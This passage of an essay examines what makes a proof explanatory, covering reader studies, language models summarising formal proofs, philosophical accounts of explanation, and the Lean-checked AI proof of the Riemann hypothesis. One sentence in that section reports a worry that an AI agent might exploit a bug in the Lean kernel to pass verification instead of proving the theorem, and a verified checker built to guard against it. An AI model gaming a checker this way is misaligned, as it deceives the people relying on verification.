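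The instructor's preference may partly reflect how fully people wrote out their answers. For example, one theorem was that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is a perfect square for every integer n. If p = n(n + 3), then (n + 1)(n + 2) = p + 2, and the whole expression is p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)². A student who had used the chatbot described this argument in words, and one who had used the tool wrote out the algebra. The instructor preferred the algebra and called the other answer imprecise. Two other graders who scored a set of descriptions agreed closely on how detailed each one was, but much less on how much understanding it showed. The higher scores on the other questions are better evidence that people understood more.

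The students did not improve, however, at putting the scrambled steps of a proof back in order. They placed 59 per cent correctly after using the tool and 64 per cent after using the chatbot, and the difference was not significant.

The Lean version may have mattered less than how quickly people could try examples. Participants looked at an average of 10.8 examples with the tool but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions. The researchers accept that this may explain the gain, but add that the link to Lean made switching between examples so quick. Lara Alcock and Nicola Wilkinson's earlier "e-Proofs" project used videos that linked each statement to the ones it depended on. Students liked the videos, but their comprehension did not measurably improve. This resembles the Dresden finding that people preferred trees but did not score better on them.

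The explorable proofs study had no condition in which people received only the written proof, and it did not test what they remembered later. It also used only short proofs that suited the tool.

A link between prose and a formal proof can also be faulty. For one of the study's proofs, the software recovered 19 of the 22 dependencies between steps. The researchers warn that readers may trust an incorrect worked example more because a formal proof seems to support it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean to check them. Of 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error.

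### Proofs put into words by language models

Formal notation is an obstacle for most readers. Alrabbaa and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kuhn, who found that people understand the statements of an ontology better in restricted English than in a common notation built from keywords such as "SubTypeOf". Translating a proof into English is harder than translating a single statement, because someone has to decide what to leave out.

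One method translates each step of a formal proof into natural language using templates, then summarises the result in stages. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) reports that the texts it produced from university-level proofs captured 86 per cent of the key points. In *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025), language models explained single steps in solving a logic puzzle about shading cells in a grid. The wording was often imprecise for the trivial steps, but it improved slightly when the model received only the facts relevant to the step.

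In *ProofTeller* (2025), Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues tested whether language models can pick out what matters in a long proof. They took 150 proofs from automated reasoners, 50 each about cell biology, recipes and drone flights. Nine language models had to choose up to three key steps, summarise the proof, and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a school pupil or a drone pilot. Two graduate students did the same work for comparison.

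The students chose steps from all levels of the proofs, while the language models mostly chose steps close to the conclusion. On a scale where the conclusion has depth 0 and the deepest step has depth 1, the students' choices had an average depth of about 0.4, and no language model spread its choices the way the students did. The gap was largest for drones, where the students' average was at least 0.5.

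One proof about a drone starts from a damaged rotor and derives that there is rotor damage. Since the drone is also at risk of physical damage, a warning of drone damage follows, then a warning in general, and finally a warning of level 5. The last few steps only turn one kind of warning into another. A person wrote a message telling the pilot that a propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced. A small language model wrote one that traced the level 5 warning back to a warning of damage, without mentioning the propeller.

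Five people then rated messages from four of the language models and from the students. The students' messages averaged 4.96 for faithfulness to the proof, and the language models' averaged between 3.67 and 4.44. The students' messages averaged 4.59 for how well they suited the reader, and the language models' averaged between 3.54 and 3.89. Some mistakes were logical. For example, Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly wrote that two classes were equivalent when the proof showed only that one was contained in the other.

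Jobanputra and colleagues argue that the preference for late steps makes the messages worse. One expert rated messages from 20 drone cases in which a language model had chosen late steps, and three of the four language models scored below their own overall averages. The comparison is rough because those averages cover all three subjects and come from five raters. All nine language models were small or old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may do better.

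### A proof or only the premises

None of these studies shows whether people understand a conclusion better with a proof than without one. In 2022 Alrabbaa and colleagues left comparing proofs with justifications to future work, and expected a larger effect there than from comparing formats. There still appears to be no published study that tests understanding after giving some readers a proof and others only the premises.

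An experiment by Matthew Horridge and colleagues provides some evidence on how well people manage without a proof. Fourteen students saw sets of premises, each with a conclusion, and had to decide whether the conclusion followed. It always did, though the students didn't know this. *Generating Comprehensible Explanations in Description Logic* (Engström, Nizamani and Strannegård, 2014) reprints the results for five problems. Three had a success rate of 57 per cent, or eight students. Four students solved another, and only one solved the hardest. Horridge and colleagues concluded that on one of the three easier problems, the students had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

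People often can't see that a conclusion follows when they have only a justification, so a proof could help a lot. But no comparison group of students saw proofs for the same problems, and recognising that a conclusion follows is only part of understanding why it does.

Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues added an experiment to *ProofTeller* in 2026 that comes closest to a direct comparison. They gave two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral 3.2 24B, either a full proof or only its justification, and asked for a short message to the reader. Seven experts then judged which of the two messages was better.

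| Subject | Comparisons | Message from proof better | Message from justification better | Tie or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 17.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Recipes | 40 | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
| Drones | 40 | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| All | 120 | 40.0% | 23.3% | 36.7% |

Proofs lead overall only because of the drone cases. In the biology and recipe cases combined, the justification gave the better message 25 times and the proof 15 times.

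Jobanputra and colleagues note that the proofs led to more general wording. In one drone case, the message based on the proof warned of a possible crash because there was a rock ahead. The message based on the justification gave the rock's grid position and mentioned high speed, but left the pilot to work out the danger. In a biology case, the general wording was a disadvantage. The message based on the justification named glioblastoma, a type of cancer, while the one based on the proof referred only to "cancer models". The researchers suggest that the language model may have relied on the later steps of the proof, which no longer mentioned the specific disease.

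This experiment tests whether a proof helps a language model write explanations. The experts judged the quality of the messages, but nobody checked whether a pilot or a school pupil understood the conclusion better after reading them.

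## Is every valid proof an explanation?

Aristotle thought that only some valid proofs explain their conclusions. He distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), both are logically sound, but only a demonstration of the reasoned fact starts from what makes the conclusion true. The earlier derivation of "the alarm is ringing" from "Mary is calling" is only a demonstration of the fact.

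Aristotle believed that mathematics contains demonstrations of the reasoned fact, which are proofs that show why a result is true, but the ancient commentator Proclus thought that some of Euclid's proofs do not qualify. To show that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, Euclid extends one side and uses the resulting exterior angle. Proclus accepted the proof but considered the exterior angle only a sign of the result, since the angles have the same sum whether or not anyone extends the side.

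### Explaining an event by deriving it

A very influential modern account makes derivation the core of explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, give the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms too, and it expands more than glass does. We can deduce the drop and the rise from facts about the thermometer together with laws about heat, and for Hempel and Oppenheim this deduction explains what happened. They set four conditions:

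- The description of the event follows logically from the premises.
- The premises include general laws, and the derivation needs them.
- Observation or experiment could in principle test the premises.
- The premises are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that predictions have the same form as explanations. We have an explanation if we find the premises after we know that the event has happened, and a prediction if we derive the event before it happens.

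A flagpole and its shadow provide a counterexample to this. Light travels in straight lines, so on level ground the height h of a pole, the length s of its shadow and the angle θ of the sun above the horizon are related by h = s × tan θ. When the sun is at 45 degrees, tan θ is 1, so we can derive the length of a 10 m shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Both derivations meet all four conditions, but only the first is an explanation. The pole is 10 m high because someone made it that high. We can also derive the sun's angle from the pole and the shadow, but they don't explain where the sun is.

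The derivation from the shadow is still useful for measuring the pole without climbing it. Like Mary's call, it gives a good reason to believe the conclusion.

Another standard counterexample concerns relevance rather than direction. Suppose a magician casts a spell on some table salt. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so this salt will dissolve in water. The premises are true and the argument is valid, but the spell is irrelevant to why the salt dissolves. The premises even form a justification, since the conclusion follows from neither premise alone.

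In *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, Lange (2009) says that philosophers with rival theories of explanation agree that these arguments explain nothing. They disagree about what is missing. Wesley Salmon thought it was information about causes. The pole causes the shadow by blocking sunlight, but the shadow has no effect on the pole, and the spell has no effect on the salt. For Salmon, an explanation only has to give information about causes and need not be an argument.

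Philip Kitcher kept the idea that explanations are derivations but judged them as part of a larger system. The best system derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, and an explanation is a derivation that belongs to it. The patterns must also be stringent, or anything could count as an instance of them. We can already derive the sizes of objects, even those in the dark, from how people made them or how they grew. A separate pattern for deriving sizes from shadows would add no new conclusions, so it is not part of the best system.

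Appealing to causes resolves the flagpole case more simply, but not every explanation is causal. We cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three friends because 23 is not divisible by 3, and this fact about numbers does not cause anything. Pure mathematics has no causes, yet mathematicians say that some proofs show why a theorem holds and others don't.

### What could make a mathematical proof explanatory

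Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characterising property, one that distinguishes an object in the theorem from others of its kind. If we put a different object into the proof, we should be able to see how the theorem changes or fails.

Steiner's example is a proof that √2 is irrational. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². The prime factorisation of any square contains each prime an even number of times. So 2 occurs an even number of times in a² but an odd number in 2b², and the two cannot be equal. Replacing 2 with 3 and counting threes proves that √3 is irrational. The proof fails for 4 because 4b² contains an even number of twos, and √4 is indeed rational, since it equals 2. The more familiar proof assumes that a/b is in lowest terms and shows that a and b must both be even. Steiner considered it less explanatory because it does not show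 as clearly how the result depends on the prime factorisation of the number under the root.

The proposal fits this example well, but critics soon found others it doesn't fit. Michael Resnik and David Kushner offered a proof that meets the criterion but doesn't explain its result. They also offered a proof of the intermediate value theorem that fails the criterion, although it seems to explain if any proof does. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu objected to relying on philosophers' intuitions, so they chose a proof in analysis whose author, Alfred Pringsheim, had written that it gave the "true reason" for the result. They argued that Steiner's criterion could not account for this proof.

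Hafner and Mancosu also tested Kitcher's account on three ways of proving theorems about real closed fields, number systems with the same basic algebra as the real numbers. One way is to prove a statement for the real numbers and then use a general result to transfer it to all the other systems. The mathematician Gregory Brumfiel refused to use such proofs because they "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it". Kitcher's account ranked the methods differently than mathematicians such as Brumfiel did. Counting patterns also seems to overrate mechanical methods, since a truth table is a single pattern that settles every question of entailment in propositional logic. Kitcher could reply that his account is meant for assessing a whole body of knowledge, not individual proofs.

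In the nineteenth century, Bernard Bolzano thought that truths have an objective order, in which some ground others, and that a good proof follows this order. Recent theories of grounding develop the idea. A ground is what something holds in virtue of. For example, "it is cold and it is raining" holds in virtue of "it is cold" and "it is raining", and neither of these holds in virtue of the longer statement. Grounding thus gives explanation a direction, as causation does in the flagpole case.

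Lange (2025), in *Explanatory Proofs and Grounding in Mathematics*, uses two proofs of the same fact to test whether every valid proof is an explanation. The fact is that the digit 7 occurs 50,000 times in the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. One proof lists the numbers and counts every 7. The other adds 0 to the list and writes every number with five digits, so that 1 becomes 00001. The added zeros don't change the number of sevens. The list now has 100,000 numbers and 500,000 digits, and each of the ten digits occurs equally often, so 7 occurs 500,000 / 10 = 50,000 times.

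The shorter proof is plainly a better explanation than the count, even though it depends on extra zeros that have no part in the original fact. If proofs explained by giving grounds, the count should be better, because it lists the individual sevens that ground the total of 50,000. Lange's opponent Maarefi replies that the count does explain a little, and that the context determines which grounds matter. Lange answers that the first point assumes what is in dispute, and that the second needs an account of how context determines this.

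Lange thinks that a proof explains a theorem when it traces a striking feature of the theorem to a similar feature of the set-up. The total here is striking because it is half of 100,000, and the proof shows where both the half and the 100,000 come from. Each number has five digits, each digit has ten possibilities, and 5/10 is a half. Lange thinks that if a theorem has no striking feature, there is nothing to explain beyond the fact that it is true.

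Dowek reaches a similar position from logic. Ordinary long multiplication proves that 12345679 × 36 = 444444444, but leaves the row of fours looking like a coincidence. A better proof starts from 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 and multiplies both sides by n, for any digit n from 1 to 9. The row of fours is the case n = 4. Dowek defines an explanation as a proof that first establishes a general statement by one argument for all cases, then applies it to the case in question. Checking the nine digits one at a time would also prove the general statement, but would not count as an explanation.

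These examples partly support the preference for proofs over model checking. Counting the sevens resembles checking every model, and the shorter proof resembles a derivation from a general rule. But the count is also a valid proof, and a derivation made by applying inference rules can be just a long list of cases.

### The dispute over induction

Mathematicians often use induction to prove that all natural numbers have some property. They show that 1 has the property and that whenever a number k has it, k + 1 has it too. For example, induction can prove that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. For n = 1, the sum is 1 and the formula gives 1 × 2/2 = 1. If the formula is right for k, then adding k + 1 gives k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is what the formula gives for k + 1.

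Kitcher and James Robert Brown considered such proofs explanatory, while Steiner, Gila Hanna, and Hafner and Mancosu did not. Few of them gave any argument. Lange tried to settle the matter by assuming little more than that mathematical explanations cannot be circular.

The argument compares the usual proof with one that starts from 5. The numbers from 1 to 5 add up to 15, which equals 5 × 6/2. The upward step is the same as before, and a downward step is added. If the formula is right for k, then subtracting k from the sum gives k(k + 1)/2 − k = (k − 1)k/2, which is the formula for k − 1. Going up and down from 5 reaches every natural number, so this proof is also valid.

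Lange then reasons as follows.

1. The two proofs differ only in where they start, so if one is explanatory, the other is too.
2. If the usual proof is explanatory, the case of 1 helps to explain every other case, including that of 5.
3. If the proof from 5 is explanatory, the case of 5 helps to explain the case of 1.
4. The two cases cannot each help to explain the other, so neither proof is explanatory.

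Alan Baker rejected the first step of Lange's argument. The proof from 5 needs an extra, downward step, so the usual proof may be more explanatory because it is more economical. This objection exposes a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that any inductive proof explains. Dougherty questioned whether Lange can treat the two as different proofs. If they are one proof presented in two ways, comparing them doesn't produce a circle.

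Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2012), in *Explanation by induction?*, dispute the second and third steps. The usual proof concludes that every number has the property. Even if the case of 1 helps to explain that general truth, it doesn't follow that it helps to explain the case of 5, unless general truths explain their instances. Hoeltje and colleagues argue that the instances explain the general truth instead. "A and B" is true because A is true and B is true, and "every number has the property" is like a very long "and" statement. The cases of 1 and 5 can then both help to explain the general truth without explaining each other, which avoids the circle.

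This seems to me the central point of the dispute. Hoeltje and colleagues also disagree here with Dowek, who explains a particular multiplication by a general statement.

The two positions may be closer than they look. Dowek requires one argument that covers all the cases, and Hoeltje and colleagues accept that something may hold because it is a law that such things hold, even if the general statement alone does not explain it.

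Hoeltje and colleagues also defend induction, with qualifications. They argue that if we know why a property holds for 1 and why it passes from each number to the next, we can work out why it holds for any given number. They leave open whether this amounts to knowing why it holds for all numbers. If the proof of either part doesn't explain why that part holds, induction cannot supply the missing explanation. So the form of a proof does not settle whether it explains, and we have to look at the reasoning within its steps.

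### What mathematicians say when asked

Most of these arguments rely on examples that the philosopher expects readers to judge in the same way. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, doubted that mathematicians judge proofs so uniformly. They showed 112 mathematicians a short geometrical proof and asked how well each of 20 adjectives described it. The answers varied widely on all four qualities that the adjectives measured: aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. "Explanatory" was not among the adjectives, although in an earlier study mathematicians tended to apply it to proofs they found useful, precise and not intricate.

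A more direct experiment found much more agreement. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) showed 38 research mathematicians, 16 in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers, pairs drawn from nine proofs that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Each mathematician saw 20 pairs and chose the proof in each that better explained why the statement holds. The researchers told them not to think about how a particular audience might receive the proofs.

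The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons, to turn the 760 choices into a score for each proof. If two proofs have scores βᵢ and βⱼ, the probability that a mathematician prefers the first is e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

| Proof | How it proceeds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | rearranges and factorises the equation, in brief prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | simply states the factorisation | 1.23 |
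| Substitution | replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | shows that the two sides differ if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
| Two-column | gives the elementary argument in much more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | expands the equation as a series | −0.25 |
| Visual | reshapes a cube with sides of length x | −1.97 |
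| Experimental | finds approximate solutions by computer | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random groups, calculated each group's scores and correlated them. A correlation of 1 would mean complete agreement. The average correlation was 0.95 for the whole sample, and the scores from Auckland and Rutgers had a correlation of 0.91.

The proof by contradiction scored far above the visual one, although many philosophers have held that proofs by contradiction rarely explain and that pictures often do. The study had only one example of each, so it is weak evidence about pictures or proofs by contradiction in general, and the visual and experimental arguments may not count as proofs. The mathematicians also agreed about which proofs explained the equation better, even though on Lange's view there should be little to explain, because the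 equation has no obvious striking feature.

The elementary and two-column proofs contain the same mathematical argument, but by the formula above a mathematician would prefer the elementary one about 85 per cent of the time. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail hinders expert readers. If so, the mathematicians were partly judging how easy the proofs were to understand, despite the instructions. Their agreement may then show only that they have similar training, and they might agree less about a harder theorem in a specialised field.

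### Does it depend on the reader?

Resnik and Kushner doubted that any proof explains in a sense beyond giving people information relevant to their interests. They also claimed that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining. Mejía Ramos and colleagues report an earlier analysis of research papers that partly supports this second claim. It found that mathematicians use the language of explanation, but about half as often as physicists.

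Later accounts define the reader's role more precisely. For Sven Delarivière, Joachim Frans and Bart Van Kerkhove, a proof explains a theorem to someone if it helps that person gain the relevant abilities. Steiner's proof about √2 may do this for a reader who knows about prime factorisation but not for one who doesn't. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos define an explanation as something that produces understanding. They expect an explanatory proof to draw attention to its important part, help readers organise what they know, and avoid overloading their working memory. On such a view, cutwidth, which estimates how many statements a reader must remember at once, measures something that affects whether a proof explains. It also follows that a correct proof nobody can read explains nothing, a worry that Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) raises about computer-verified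 proofs.

What a reader already knows can also change the question. In a trick that Lange discusses, someone picks two numbers, x and y, and continues the list by adding the last two numbers each time. The sum of the first ten numbers is always 11 times the seventh. Algebra explains this by showing that the sum is 55x + 88y and the seventh number is 5x + 8y. But a reader who sees this may wonder why 11 turns up in both 55 and 88. The algebra doesn't explain that, because it works out the two totals separately. A better explanation would have to treat them together. Lange accepts that what is striking depends on context, but points out that mathematicians in the same context usually agree about it.

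Even the flagpole example depends partly on context. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen told a story about a man who built a tower to a certain height so that its shadow would reach a certain place. Here the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower, but only because the builder's wish for a shadow of that length helped cause the tower to be that high. The story changes the facts as well as the reader's interests, so it doesn't show that explanation depends only on interests.

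### Choosing among a reasoner's proofs

A program given the formula relating a flagpole's height, the length of its shadow and the sun's angle can derive any one of them from the other two. The logic doesn't mark any one of these derivations as the explanation. Size, depth and cutwidth don't distinguish them either, because the derivations have the same shape. To choose between them, the program would need further information, such as which facts cause which, or what the user wants to know.

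How much this matters depends on the subject. Dowek gives the example of a bank that rejects all loan applications without a guarantor. If an applicant has no guarantor, the rejection follows from the rule, and the derivation also explains it, because the bank made the decision by applying the rule. The derivation would still explain the rejection if the rule were unfair, such as a rule against people with a certain eye colour. The applicant could then at least see the rule and object to it.

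Medical diagnosis usually reasons from effects to causes. MYCIN used rules to infer which organism was probably causing an infection from laboratory results and symptoms. A doctor who read the rules could see why the program had reached its diagnosis, but the symptoms did not explain why the patient had the infection, just as a pole's shadow does not explain the pole's height.

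## What does the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis explain?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof consisted of about 17.5 million lines of Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, and came without a readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account, in which he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

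The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which for numbers s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. The function extends in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. The zeros determine how far the primes can deviate from their average distribution, so the hypothesis sets a tight limit on that deviation.

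*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Because knowing that the hypothesis holds was enough to establish these results, the proof confirmed all of them at once, even though nobody could yet explain it.

### What the programs checked

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, confirmed the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, which answer four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had asked on 12 November about any Lean proof written by AI.

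1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. Without this check, the files might have changed a definition and proved something trivial.
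4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, went through the exported proof and accepted it.

Only the first check needed human judgement, and it involved little reading. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the proof's 175,187 files, shows that two of them contain the whole claim. Someone who understands those two can know what the theorem states without opening the rest.

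The fourth check depends on the checkers themselves. In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects every proof. In 2026 AI systems became very good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) calls this worry theoretical in *Riemann con leche*, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, to address it. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

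Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that another checker, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need more than 200 days to read it.

A derivation shows what its conclusion depends on, and this one lists every dependency. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the final theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and depend on 1,484,729 declarations, mostly definitions and lemmas. But a list that long doesn't help a reader find the few lemmas that contain the main idea.

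On 24 November the technology news site The Register quoted Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", a remark McBurnett repeats. Buzzard called it a theorem, so the remark doesn't cast doubt on the result. Mathematicians had what Aristotle called a demonstration of the fact, which shows that something is true, but not yet a demonstration of the reasoned fact, which shows why.

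### Shortening the proof

Volunteers started trimming the Lean files straight away. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, gives these line counts.

| Date (2026) | Version | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge's original | 17,507,967 |
| 25 November | separate "readable edition" | 477,927 |
| 26 November | original after trimming by volunteers | 13,737,791 |
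| 27 November | readable edition after further edits | 480,238 |

The trimming removed about a fifth of the original. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic made a much larger reduction by rewriting the whole proof with Claude, and the Lean community adopted their version. Rubinstein puts the readable edition at about 300,000 lines, and it is unclear why the two counts differ. The group also made a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, which passed all of Rubinstein's checks on 26 November.

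After that, progress slowed. By the morning of 27 November, volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the number of declarations behind the final theorem had fallen by only 1.5 per cent. Dehaye, who worked on the zeta function about fifteen years ago, thinks that getting much further will take a bigger step.

A shorter proof doesn't necessarily explain more. Dehaye notes that the shortened proof at one point uses a positive number that it never computes. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't show where the number comes from.

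A theorem can be well understood even if its Lean file is huge. In September 2026, Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). That file is nearly as long as Alpöge's, but experts had already been studying the readable proof for about thirty years, whereas the Lean version came first for the Riemann hypothesis.

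### What people can follow so far

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts.

1. Certain weighted counts of the primes and their powers never exceed their expected values by much.
2. If so, no zero of the zeta function has a real part greater than ½.
3. Apart from −2, −4 and so on, the zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, which the second part rules out, so all these zeros have real part exactly ½.

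The symmetry in the third part, which Riemann already knew about, explains why the special value is ½. Lange thinks an explanation should account for this kind of striking feature.

The second part is also possible to follow, at least in outline. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and let γ ≈ 0.577 be Euler's constant. One of the weighted counts, with its expected value subtracted, is

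G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Each zero with real part β adds a wave to G whose height grows like y^β. If the hypothesis is true, all the waves grow like √y. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like y^0.6, and between y = 1 and y = 10²⁰ such a wave grows a hundred times more than one that grows like √y. Since a wave goes up as well as down, an upper limit on G is enough to exclude this zero, provided that the limit grows more slowly than y^0.6. The proof itself puts the limit on a combination of several such functions, and only over certain ranges of y, but the idea is similar.

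The first part is the difficult one, since it has to show why the limit holds. The proof chains together about √x theta lifts, where x is the size of the numbers involved and each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. It also needs results from several other advanced areas of number theory.

Naskręcki's project had a computer confirm that the hypothesis follows if one assumes the limit. People can isolate the hard part this way because the proof is a derivation with intermediate statements, so they can assume one statement and check what follows from it separately. A program that only answered "yes" would not have given them any intermediate statements to examine.

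The readable accounts are all incomplete at the same point. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini and published in a second version dated 22 November, derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen statements without fully proving any of them. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account, also with Claude, that lists the steps it assumes without proof. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation based on this earlier work in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but did not derive one of the arithmetic bounds it needs.

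Many people want an explanation. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk by Thorne, a number theorist.

Alpöge's derivation was confirmed correct within about a day of its release. Nearly two weeks later, people could explain why the hypothesis follows from the limit, but they had not yet fully explained why the limit holds.

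### An AI proof that experts unpacked

An AI proof from the previous month was easier to understand. On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros have real parts below some fixed number less than 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says this weaker hypothesis implies most of the consequences of the full one.

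Experts had worked through this proof by 19 October, when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared, but were still trying to understand what it could mean. The proof needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas came from earlier work by Dunn and Radziwiłł, who were among the people studying the proof.

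Alpöge's proof is harder to understand. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people know all of that well. OpenAI had also released papers, whereas Alpöge released only Lean code. We can't tell from two cases which difference matters more, but an AI system having found a proof clearly doesn't prevent experts from understanding it.

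### Does a proof have to be readable?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians need proofs they can understand and share. They say a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. For most of history, proving something new also meant grasping the ideas that make it true.

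De Toffoli and Duede also discuss a difficulty for this view. Ordinary proofs leave gaps and often contain small mistakes, but they are usually said to establish their conclusions because someone could expand them into complete formal proofs. That makes the formal proof the ideal, and Alpöge's proof meets it better than any textbook proof does. De Toffoli and Duede respond that the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

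De Toffoli and Duede's argument seems to me stronger as a point about understanding than about grounds for belief. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a checker on Alpöge's files, while most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem have never checked its proof. They themselves accept that mathematicians have to trust each other outside their own fields. But someone who runs a checker learns nothing about primes beyond the theorem itself.

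A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months studying it. Within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil reported that readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Around ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

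Terence Tao had already urged mathematicians to give less weight to being the first to prove something and more to digesting proofs in "Mathematics in the age of AI", a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026. For Tao, digestion includes explaining and refereeing a proof, and eventually finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". On 20 November he compared three new results by how digested they were. One was a readable proof about fluid flow, another was readable but incomplete, and Alpöge's was the least digested.

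Others expect people to extract the ideas in time. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to explanations of what is new in the proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects this to take years. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT imagine AI agents that turn large numbers of machine-made proofs into a form people can read. Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics so far "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past interesting ones.

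A readable account may also fail to match the proof that the computer checked. In October 2026 Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the written proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the Lean proof. Checking the Lean proof therefore did not establish that the written one was correct. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof, but it could arise with any guide that people or AI systems now write, because the checks of November 2026 cover only the Lean files.

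## When is there no derivation to be had?

Alpöge's proof is nearly impossible to read, but people can work on shortening it. A program that checks models may report that a conclusion holds without producing a proof. Often someone could still supply a derivation. In other cases, the rules allow no derivation, the shortest one is too long to write down, or the answer is a number that depends on all the models together.

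### Derivations that the program left out

Every entailment in first-order logic has a derivation. Kurt Gödel proved this result, known as the completeness theorem, in his 1929 doctoral dissertation. So if a program establishes a first-order entailment by checking models, a derivation exists, even though the program didn't produce it.

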